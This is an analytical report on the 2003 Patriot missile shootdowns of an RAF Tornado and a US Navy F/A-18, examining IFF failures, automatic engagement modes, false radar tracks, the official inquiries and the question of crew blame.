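# Tested and combat performance of Patriot crews in the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

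## How a Patriot crew accepted or rejected a target in 2003

Patriot is a truck-mounted air and missile defence system that entered US Army service in 1984. The Army bought it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range rockets that Iraq fired in the wars of 1991 and 2003. A battery's radar detects objects, a computer estimates what each one is, and a small crew watches the results on screens and can permit or stop a launch.

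During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The military calls such friendly fire fratricide. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counted eleven engagements in which US Patriot units fired during that war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed these aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and studied the shootdowns for the Army afterwards.

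### The crew and its superiors

The battery is the basic fighting unit. It has one radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, radio masts and an engagement control station, which is a shelter on the back of a truck. Nobody sits at the radar during an air battle. The crew in the control station operates the radar and launchers remotely, by cable and radio link.

Two people in a Patriot crew make the decisions, an officer and an enlisted operator, each at a display console. Under the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual written when aircraft were the main threat, one starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. A third soldier handles communications.

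Up to six batteries form a battalion, which controls the air battle from a similar shelter called the Information and Coordination Central, or ICC. The ICC has no radar of its own. A tactical director and an assistant work at its two consoles, where they see the tracks from all the batteries. They resolve conflicts when two units identify the same object differently, and they can order a battery to engage. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter from about 2000, the director talks to brigade headquarters about identification on one voice circuit, while the assistant uses another for engagements.

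The Air Force had operational control of the Army's Patriot units. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) told units to expect tight central control of their fire to prevent fratricide whenever friendly air forces held air superiority. The manual also describes "management by exception", in which controllers step in to stop prohibited engagements but do not try to direct every engagement. A battery that lost its communications could fight on its own.

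In 2003 a crew could also fire in self-defence without waiting for the Air Force. This exception covered anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar emissions and so threaten the battery itself. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the Tornado engagement as a permissible act of self-defence against what the system had classified as such a missile. Crews could not count on much outside help. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Its closest link was to its battalion, and in some cases even that link was weak.

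### From radar echo to hostile symbol

When the radar detects an object, the software opens a track, a running record of it that the crew sees as a symbol with a position, speed and class. Once the track is steady, the battery reports it to the ICC, whose computer compares it with tracks from other batteries and neighbouring units. If it matches one, the ICC sends back whatever identity the object already has; otherwise, the ICC opens a new file for it.

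The computer then has two things to settle, what the object is and whose it is.

The first is classification, which depends largely on how the object moves. A jet at airliner speed flies almost level, while a ballistic missile descends steeply and fast. Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at MIT, plotted the flight paths he thought Patriot's software expected in 2003: aircraft at Mach 0.85 and Mach 2.5, a cruise missile, and several ballistic missiles of Iraqi types. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, he treats altitude, speed and rate of descent as the features that could make a track look like a ballistic missile. As the title indicates, this is a reconstruction from outside.

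At least in the 1987 manual, the computer identifies a track by points. It adds points when the track behaves as a friend should, for instance by keeping to a safe-passage corridor or below an agreed speed, and subtracts them when the track comes from a hostile area, enters a prohibited one or emits jamming. Every few seconds it uses the total to label the track friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The Army supplied three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, and kept them classified.

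The computer also checks the reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded radio question, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Mode 1 uses a simple unencrypted code. Mode 4 is encrypted, so both sides need the right keys. The computer gives a valid Mode 4 reply far more weight than a Mode 1 reply. It immediately labels the track a "true friend", overriding any identity an operator has given it. Operators can revoke this label but cannot assign it by hand.

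IFF can confirm only that a target is friendly, not that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong code gives no valid reply, just as a hostile aircraft would not, and a missile has no transponder. This limit mattered in 2003 because Mode 4, the Defense Science Board judged, "performed very poorly". The board added that training exercises had already shown this. In November 2001 a Pentagon council had told the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures. This led to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), published three months before the invasion.

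Identity then determines whether the system may fire. Commanders set one of three weapons control statuses for the battery's whole area or for parts of it. The system may automatically engage hostile and unknown tracks under "weapons free", but only hostile tracks under "weapons tight". It may not automatically engage any track under "weapons hold", although an operator can still engage a hostile one by hand. An operator must change the label on a track labelled a friend before firing on it. These rules apply to Patriot as an anti-aircraft weapon. The manual appeared in 1987, a year before the Army began adding missile defence, and the public manuals do not give the equivalent rules for a track the computer has classed as a missile.

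### Consent, veto and the launcher switch

The system puts qualifying targets in a queue, with the most threatening first. In semi-automatic mode, it proposes targets and an operator must press a switch to engage each one. This is an example of what this report calls confirm mode, in which the system cannot fire without a person's consent. In automatic mode, the system works through the queue and fires unless a person stops it.

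*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond to levels five and six. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then acts. A crew that does nothing about a wrong target therefore rejects it in semi-automatic mode but accepts it in automatic mode.

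Patriot has separate mode settings for identification and engagement, so the computer can still identify targets automatically when engagement is semi-automatic. In 1987 the U.S. Army preferred automatic identification because it considered the computer faster, more reliable and more consistent than its operators. An operator who had to approve every shot would therefore usually be relying on the computer's identification of the target.

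In automatic mode, operators could override an engagement or destroy an interceptor missile in flight. But Hawley describes the mode as mostly all-or-none, with little opportunity to influence the steps by which the computer reached a decision.

Crews could also control firing, more crudely, through the status of the launchers. A launcher on "standby" cannot fire and a launcher at "ready" can. After the first shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look at each target before the system could engage it. The computer could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking and queuing targets without launching anything. But if a battery was in automatic mode with a hostile track in its queue, an order to bring the launchers to ready was in effect an order to fire.

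### Why missile defence favoured automatic mode

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the logic of automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account rests on Hawley's memory of a conversation, but the resemblance is clear. Once Safeguard's crew had permission to begin, the computer controlled most of the battle. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit and its users would accept almost any risk.

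Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly fighters, drones and radar clutter, where objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley took part in studies of the system before it entered service and concluded that its engagement logic was "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. He says the Army first advised units not to use automatic mode. The 1987 manual instead leaves the choice to each unit's standing procedures.

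Hawley thinks ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and intercepting them takes too many quick calculations, for anyone to do the work by hand. He also accepts the case for automation against a mass attack, which would overwhelm a crew that checked every target. In 1991 Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was pleased with the result. Hawley and colleagues report that in 2003 crews again engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, which operators monitored.

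### False tracks, misclassified tracks and the checks for each

A false track has no real object behind it, while a misclassified track follows a real object that the computer has mislabelled, such as an aircraft labelled as a missile. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent the war with a Patriot battery, described both in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004). He said that some of the "incoming" missiles on the screens did not exist "at all in time and space" and that others were American aircraft.

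Patriot radars had produced false tracks before 2003. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, officials refer to a "flurry" of Patriot false targets in the early days of the 1991 war. Postol suggested how false tracks could have arisen in 2003. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return. Suppose a second Patriot radar nearby illuminates the same aircraft, and the first radar picks up that echo too, a ten-thousandth of a second after its own. The signal travels 30 kilometres in that time. The first radar's calculation halves this distance to account for the trip out and back, so it plots a second object 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. At certain aircraft heights and distances between the radars, this false object would appear to descend at the speed and angle of a short-range ballistic missile.

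Misclassifying a real aircraft and tracking a missile that doesn't exist are easy to confuse, but different checks catch the two errors. In 2007 Hawley listed the F/A-18 as an aircraft that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Ten years later he described a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, and an interceptor that found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

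A crew member who doubted a track had several things to try:

- **Read the numbers.** Speed and altitude might expose an aircraft under a missile's label. They would be much less use against a ghost of the kind that Postol describes, since the computer calls it a missile because its numbers fit.
- **Repeat the IFF query.** The U.S. Army's 1987 procedure let the ICC ask a battery to interrogate a track again, with an alert if no complete answer came within four seconds. A misclassified aircraft with a working transponder could clear itself this way. A false track can never answer, and to the crew its silence looks just like a missile's.
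- **Ask who else sees it.** The ICC's display showed which batteries were tracking an object. A real one should appear on other radars that cover the same airspace, while interference might affect only one. This check needed a working link to the battalion.
- **Overrule the computer.** Operators could change an identity by hand, or drop a track and see whether the radar picked it up again. The manual even told them to drop certain jamming tracks if the raw radar trace looked like clutter.

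All of these checks took time. Hawley says the crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to decide, although another account puts it at about a minute. A minute would have left room for more than one check, but a single IFF query could use up nearly half of the shorter time.

### What Patriot was there to do

The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's task in 2003 as defending against tactical ballistic missiles. The system could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all.

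A crew had no reason to fire at a symbol marked as an aircraft, so friendly pilots were in danger when the system mislabeled their aircraft as missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot batteries were operating, and only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small probability of error could produce a shootdown. Yet it describes the operating procedure as largely automatic and says crews were trained to trust the software.

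Hawley writes that the Patriot programme knew its track classification was unreliable and assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. The rejection rate, the share of false or misclassified hostile tracks that a crew declines to engage, would settle the question. The public record contains no such figure from before the war. This section therefore compares how well the Army expected its crews to reject wrong targets, and its evidence for that expectation, with how well they did so in the war.

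## What the official inquiries found about each incident

British and American officials investigated the shootdowns separately and published very different amounts. The Royal Air Force (RAF) held a Board of Inquiry into the loss of its Tornado, and in May 2004 the British government released the Ministry of Defence's six-page summary of the findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The US Army also held boards. Hawley, whose team read their documents, described the reports in 2007 as classified, so outsiders know them mainly through the phrases he quoted. US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, also investigated and had posted results on its website by December 2004, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

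Before that, the Army said little, and it was still withholding details in July 2003. That month, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on a briefing by an Army lessons-learned centre, which had concluded that electronic means of identifying aircraft had shown "low reliability". The Tornado shootdown is much better documented than the other because the British summary gives reasons as well as events.

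### The Tornado, 22 March

In the early hours of 23 March, local time (still 22 March in Britain), two RAF Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were in the second, serial number ZG710. They had run through their checks on the way back into Kuwaiti airspace and had just started descending towards Ali Al Salem air base when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. Both men died instantly.

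The battery that shot down the Tornado had been watching for ballistic missiles. Its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards it. An IFF query got no answer, and the crew fired. The RAF Board accepted that the crew had complied with its rules for self-defence. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said the immediate cause was that the battery, following those rules, misidentified the Tornado and engaged it.

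The computer mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile because its criteria for that class were very broad. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, and the criteria for anti-radiation missiles had to cover the many types available around the world. A Tornado starting its descent to land met the criteria. The Board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

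The computer used a missing IFF reply as one of the features for labeling an aircraft a missile. If the crew also took the missing reply as separate confirmation of that label, it was counting the same evidence twice.

The Board never fully established why the IFF on the Tornado, ZG710, did not respond. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that triggered no cockpit warning. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. However, ground crew had successfully tested its encrypted Mode 4 before engine start, an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times.

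This finding cleared the aircrew, whom early rumours had blamed. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that one Patriot battery first heard that the dead men were at fault, and that published news accounts said the crew had failed to turn on its IFF. The Board considered whether the navigator could have switched the set off, by accident or on purpose, and concluded that he had not. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed transponder, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the failure.

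Every coalition aircraft in Iraq also used the unencrypted Mode 1 for identification, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery's equipment. The Board counted the omission as a contributory factor. The codes could have saved the Tornado only if the failure was confined to Mode 4, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.

The codes may have been missing because the battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States. The crew had no voice or data link of its own to battalion headquarters and relied on radio relay through a neighbouring battery that had both. It therefore could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units shared. The Ministry of Defence summary concludes that, with this picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose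 IFF had failed.

The aircraft was where it was supposed to be, flying at the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. However, the return procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the likely arcs of their missiles. The Board also found that the instructions to aircrew on flying without IFF were misleading.

The Board named eight contributory factors in all, five of which concerned Patriot, its crew or its rules. Central Command announced its own conclusion on the Tornado in the same month, with a different emphasis. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command officials said that a failure in the aircraft's transponder had resulted in the misidentification.

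The two inquiries do not contradict each other on the facts. The Board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But Caplin told Parliament that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed. On this view, the broken transponder put the Tornado at risk that night, and the criteria and rules made that risk so high. The head of RAF Strike Command also recommended changes on the British side, asking that an air control authority query every aircraft's IFF after take-off and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any kind of IFF failure would set off the cockpit warning.

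### A minute or ten seconds

The RAF Board found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley put the time at less than ten seconds. The Board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as the aircraft's flight path changed.

Neither source states when its timing starts or stops. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from British and American personnel. Hawley had access to the American boards' documents but does not say where his figure comes from. He mentions it only as an example, in a paragraph about how little time crews have against ballistic missiles.

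The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) also gives 60 seconds, but it was reporting on the official findings and may have taken the number from them. It adds that the object was approaching from 23,000 feet. If that is right, the Tornado lost about 5,000 feet before the missile hit. That would be a brisk but ordinary descent for a military jet over a minute, whereas over ten seconds it would be a dive at 500 feet per second. The comparison is rough because the descent continued after the interceptor was launched, when the crew no longer had a decision to make.

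McCarthy's (2013) MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, gives an approximate timeline of events in the cockpit and the battery side by side. In it, Patriot detected the Tornado when it re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, classified it as a missile when it began its descent, and then queried its IFF. The figures might be reconciled if the minute runs from when the missile symbol first appeared and the ten seconds from when the IFF query got no response. However, no source gives this explanation, and McCarthy worked from the British summary, so his timeline is not separate evidence.

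The Board's one-minute figure is better supported. It comes from an inquiry into this one event, with physical evidence, and the Board relied on it when criticising the crew's doctrine of engaging early.

A smaller conflict concerns the crew's experience. Flight International (2004), reporting on the British findings, described the operators as "newly trained", but the Board itself called them "fully trained" and objected to what the training had covered.

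### An F-16 fires on a Patriot, 24 March

The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The Los Angeles Times reported that the pilot fired first, with an anti-radiation missile. The missile disabled the battery but hurt nobody. The crew that shot down the Tornado had mistaken it for this type of missile. Fox News, in *Centcom*, dates the F-16 incident to 25 March and describes the radar as damaged.

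Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon test director, said the pilot probably knew that a missile battery's radar was on him but may have taken it for an Iraqi one. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing. Like the Patriot crews, the pilot had very little time to identify a target from an electronic signal.

Government Executive reported that the Patriot's crew had taken cover and left the system running automatically. If so, nobody was at the consoles to accept or reject the F-16 as a target. The incident is therefore evidence about automatic mode and how units used it under fire, but not about a crew's ability to spot a wrong track.

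At a Senate hearing on 9 April, a senator asked Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, director of the Missile Defense Agency, whether human or mechanical error had caused the three incidents. "I think it may be both," he replied.

### Standby launchers and the F/A-18, 2 April

By 2 April, commanders were requiring batteries to keep their launchers on standby. They were trying to add a human confirmation step to automatic mode without losing the speed needed against ballistic missiles.

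Hawley has given two dates for the start of this practice. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that it became standard in some units after both shootdowns and that the crews wanted a second look. In 2017 he wrote that commanders made the decision between the shootdowns. The later version fits the events of 2 April better, because Riggs, writing ten months afterwards, also describes an order to bring up launchers that could not yet fire. The practice may have started in a few units after the first shootdown and spread after the second.

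Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In its first statement, carried in AFP's *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane* (2003), Central Command said the aircraft was lost at about 11.30 p.m. and acknowledged that a Patriot might have been responsible. Riggs puts the loss just after midnight. An official explanation came twenty months after the statement.

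The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the sequence of events from Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's control centre (ICC), which designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for its own position and the unit it was defending. Each report strengthened the others, and the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The ICC then ordered the launch of two missiles.

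The second battery appears to have been Echo Battery, which Riggs had travelled with earlier in the war. He had left by 2 April and relied on mostly unnamed sources, who told him that Echo's screens showed a highly credible ballistic missile, unlike any false track the crew had seen. The symbol indicated that several Patriot batteries were tracking the object, and the display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo itself. The sources also mentioned other evidence of an incoming enemy missile, which Riggs does not describe.

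Three units identified the aircraft as a missile, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed to the people in the shelters, because all three identifications may have come from a single error. Patriot batteries use the same type of radar and similar rules to classify what they detect, so two batteries may well misidentify the same aircraft. The batteries were also in contact. If the ICC's computer still passed existing identifications back to them, as it did in 1987, one battery could have received another's error as an established identification.

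Accounts differ on what happened next. According to the Post's report, the ICC ordered a launch. Hawley quotes the tactical director as saying "Bring your launchers to ready", and believes the director meant only to prepare. The batteries under his command were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher engaged as soon as it could. Riggs also describes an order to bring up the launchers, which in effect "cocked the gun" for an automated launch.

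Central Command may have been describing the same order by its effect, but the accounts differ on whether anyone decided to shoot. If Hawley and Riggs are right, no one took the second look that the standby practice was meant to guarantee.

The practice had a weakness that semi-automatic mode avoids by requiring consent to each engagement. A launcher's status is not tied to a target, so the order to go to ready released whatever the computer had in its queue. The order was also ambiguous, because an officer would use the same words whether he wanted to prepare or to fire. Only someone who had the battery's mode setting in mind would know that the effect was the same either way, and the director sat in a different shelter from the battery's crews.

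Time pressure made the mistake more likely. A director who believes that a ballistic missile is seconds from impact has good reason to order the launchers brought up while he is still unsure, because the interceptors might launch too late if he finishes checking first. Standby therefore worked as a safeguard only when nothing on the screen looked urgent. In 2011 Hawley called it "not a good solution".

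The Air Force responded to the second shootdown by withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request approval, so the decision in effect ended Patriot's role in the war. US batteries did not fire again, and by luck Iraq launched no missiles after that that needed intercepting.

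### A misread aircraft or a ghost

Central Command concluded that the operators mistook an F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley wrote the same in 2007 and 2011, but in 2017 he described a false track caused by interference. In that account, the interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and turns on its own radar seeker as it gets close. With no missile there, the seeker picked up White's aircraft instead. Hawley does not believe the crew knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18.

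More of the evidence suggests that the aircraft was mistaken for a missile. Central Command's summary and Riggs's sources both say the aircraft was displayed with a missile's symbol. Two batteries in different places also reported the object, and interference at one radar would not normally produce a matching track on another. One exception is the double echo that Postol proposed, which arises when two Patriot radars track the same aircraft.

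Hawley's later version still deserves some weight. He had studied the boards' documents, and he writes that the track was "later attributable" to interference, which sounds like a technical finding rather than a guess. He does not say whose finding it was, or why he had earlier called the aircraft misclassified. Central Command offered no competing explanation, and the Post noted that it did not explain in its summary how operators had mistaken the radar profile of an aircraft for that of a much faster missile.

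The matter may now be impossible to settle. Riggs reported that none of the electronic data recorders in Echo's battalion was working that night, and he concluded that investigators would find it nearly impossible to reconstruct the events accurately. His team had often heard soldiers complain that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. In the Tornado case, the RAF Board did have a recorder from the aircraft.

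### Who was to blame

Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in accordance with procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence. The RAF Board criticized the rules, the software and the training rather than the crew. The American Forces Press Service reported that nobody had faced charges or discipline.

Investigators disagreed about the F/A-18 shootdown. An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke from a general, for not stopping the engagement. The board held that there was enough evidence at the time to stop it even after launch, when operators could still have destroyed the missiles in flight.

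Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning "an obvious example of hindsight bias". Investigators who know the target was an F/A-18 can easily pick out the signs that pointed to an aircraft, but the director saw them among others that pointed to a missile, including the agreement of two batteries, and had only seconds to decide. Hawley also argued that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders had encouraged.

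His objection has some merit because this battalion's recorders were not working. To show that the director had enough evidence, the board needed to know what was on his screen and when, but it had no recording to consult. It would have had to rely on what witnesses remembered after they had learned the result. If the director did not realise that his order would start an engagement, he also had to realise that missiles were in the air before he could consider stopping them.

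The board's view has some merit. Terminating an engagement was part of the director's job, and a commander who gives an order should know what it will do. The director's poor training does not show that the evidence was missing. Hawley was also not a detached observer, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and regarded the shootdowns as accidents waiting to happen. His case is strongest on fairness to the director, but weaker as a claim that nobody in that position could have done better, because officers in another battery did better that same night.

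Central Command punished nobody. Its spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The report had taken more than twenty months to appear because General John Abizaid, the head of the command, had asked for a review of its findings. Frushour did not know how the review had ended, so it is unclear whether Abizaid rejected the recommended reprimand or someone dropped it earlier. Central Command had cleared the crew in the Tornado case of breaking procedures, but the Post does not report that it cleared the F/A-18 operators, and the decision not to punish them does not settle whether they broke procedures.

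White's father, Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, did not want anyone punished and told the newspaper that he did not hold "these young men" responsible. Earlier that year, he had told Riggs he was worried that low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical problems, and had objected that nobody had warned the Navy's pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

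### What each crew could have checked

The crew that fired on the Tornado made one check, the IFF query, and the result misled them. Checking the track's speed and height would have added little, because the aircraft's profile met the criteria for classification as an anti-radiation missile. Someone who knew which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and how they flew might have noticed that the track didn't match them well, but the crew had trained on generic threats.

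The crew could also have asked the neighbouring battery that relayed its messages, which had the links to battalion that the crew lacked. A minute might have been enough for a short radio exchange, but ten seconds would hardly have been, and the neighbouring battery might have needed to ask the battalion before it could answer.

The simplest check was to hold fire and keep watching, which needed no equipment. An aircraft coming in to land will sooner or later turn or level off, while an anti-radiation missile keeps closing on the radar. This is presumably why the Ministry of Defence summary says that a delay would probably have led to reclassification. But if the missile classification was correct, waiting would have used up time the crew needed to defend itself. With a minute left, the crew could have waited for part of it. With less than ten seconds, waiting would have meant accepting a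 serious risk of being hit.

On 2 April the operators compared what different units could see, which made them more certain, wrongly, that the track was a missile. Neither Riggs nor The Washington Post mentions an IFF query. The obvious remaining check was speed. A tab on the console opened what Patriot crews call track amplification data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs puts the speed of an Iraqi missile at up to three times that of sound, so the difference should have been clear if the track followed a real aircraft. If it was a ghost of the kind Hawley describes, the displayed speed might have matched a missile's and reinforced the error.

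About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery faced almost the same decision about the other F/A-18, the lead aircraft. Its symbol had suddenly changed from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, according to Riggs's sources, but its officers held back to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The sources attributed this to Alpha being further to the rear and having more time.

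Echo had a predicted impact on its own position. Its crew had not yet looked at the data when the missiles left the launcher. Someone at Echo or in the ICC may have had a few seconds to open the tab before the order to go to ready, but nobody can say how many because there is no recording of the engagement.

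## How often crews met false tracks in combat and rejected them

Nobody has published a count of the wrong tracks on which Patriot crews held fire. That count is needed, along with the two shootdowns in which wrong tracks drew fire, to judge how well crews caught the computer's errors. The evidence consists of Robert Riggs's reporting for the Dallas television station KTVT, a few Army papers, and the official figures for sorties and missiles.

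### Ghosts on the screens in Kuwait

Riggs and his crew joined the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in northern Kuwait in the weeks before the invasion. Riggs reports that the battalion's screens showed nonexistent missiles more often than mislabelled aircraft. Commanders and soldiers told him they had never seen anything like it before Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about the problem, which he said went to higher command. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demanded an explanation from a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

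The closest call that Riggs's team witnessed came at Camp Virginia, the headquarters of the Army's V Corps. Soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when a Raytheon employee burst in yelling "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers then told the reporters they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The reporters saw this happen but relied on the soldiers' account of what the symbol represented.

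Nobody fired at Camp Virginia, but the incident is only weak evidence that the crew could recognise a wrong track, because a contractor from outside the room gave the warning. Riggs does not explain how the contractor knew, or whether the soldiers already doubted the symbol.

DefenseTech's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes Riggs as saying that false tracks appeared "hundreds of times before and during the invasion". He names no source for the number and does not break it down by battery or date. The number is best taken as a rough order of magnitude from a reporter who saw some of the tracks and heard about others.

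The same article quotes logs of the air battle, which record that about twelve hours before the Tornado was lost, a battery "auto engaged a spurious track. Missile fired before they could override." Space command then confirmed that the track was spurious. The wording of the log suggests that the crew wanted to reject the target, but the system, in automatic mode, fired before they could. The interceptor killed nobody, so the incident does not appear in any count of fratricides.

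The two reports most favourable to the crews come from unnamed sources, because Riggs's team had left Echo Battery by 2 April. In one, Alpha Battery decided that night to examine the second F/A-18's flight data despite an order to launch. In the other, Echo's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once the next day, while the battery was out of contact with the battalion's control centre (ICC). Riggs's sources said Echo had authority to shoot in that situation, but its officers did not trust the system enough to act. The sources believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

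If the account is right, Echo's officers avoided a disaster. But they had unusually good reasons to doubt the tracks. Their battery had been involved in killing an American pilot the night before, and Iraq launched only a few missiles at a time during the war, so fifteen at once would have been extraordinary. The officers may also have made one decision about the whole display, so it would be wrong to count this as fifteen rejections.

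The claim about Echo's authority seems to conflict with Hawley's statement that the Air Force withdrew permission to fire in self-defence after the second shootdown. The order may not have reached a battery that had lost its link, or the sources may have been describing the earlier rule. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not check either report against a recording of the screens.

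The Tornado engagement may have been recorded no better. According to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), Postol inferred from the British findings that the battery's built-in recorder had not been running. If so, investigators had only the crew's account of what they saw and whether they had properly queried the aircraft's IFF. Four months later Postol used data from an appendix to the American report, so some electronic record evidently survived, although its origin is unclear.

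False tracks also made crews doubt real missiles. After the first successful interception, on 20 March, a soldier in an engagement control station told the KTVT team that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real. Crews had little time for such doubts, since they had to detect and engage the short-range FROG-7 rocket within roughly 90 seconds. That figure comes from a history by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the headquarters over the Patriot units, as summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

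### What the Army's papers confirm

A confidential Army briefing on lessons learned also describes false tracks. In November 2003 the Army accidentally posted it on the website of Fort Bliss, its air defence base in Texas. John Pike, who runs the research group GlobalSecurity.org, copied it before the Army took it down. According to the briefing, as Riggs quotes it, a Patriot battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks before the invasion. Nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and the briefing concluded that sharing the information could have minimised the problem.

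*Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper by a Major Douglas for the Army's air defence school, also complains, more broadly, that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told one another about "anomalies". CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites an Army report of spurious ballistic missiles at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". Douglas's paper uses almost the same words, so it and the Army report probably draw on one set of lessons rather than two independent investigations.

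The papers show that the problem of false tracks extended well beyond the battalion Riggs visited and that some units knew of it before the war. They do not report how many false tracks appeared or how often operators dismissed them.

CBS News adds that Patriot's computers usually corrected such mistakes on their own. Even a reliable total of false tracks would therefore be hard to interpret, because a crew had nothing to reject if the computer removed the missile symbol before anyone had to act. In a hypothetical case where batteries displayed 300 false missile tracks and fired at three, the crews would seem to have rejected 99%. But if the computers had cleared 290 of those tracks in time, the crews would have faced only ten real decisions and got seven right.

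### Why radars showed missiles that did not exist

The 32nd Command's history blamed "cluttered cyberspace", meaning that signals from the enormous amount of electronic equipment on the battlefield had interfered with one another and confused radars and communications. The Arms Control Association reports that this could have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley's later account also attributes the track in that shootdown to electromagnetic interference. Both are insider accounts, but the history's wording is tentative. It recommended analyzing battlefield interference, which suggests that the Army had not yet traced particular false tracks to particular signals.

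Postol's double-echo explanation involves a specific form of interference, in which one Patriot radar picks up the echo of another radar's signal from an aircraft and plots a ghost beyond the aircraft. The ghost also appears higher than the aircraft because both lie on the same upward-sloping line of sight.

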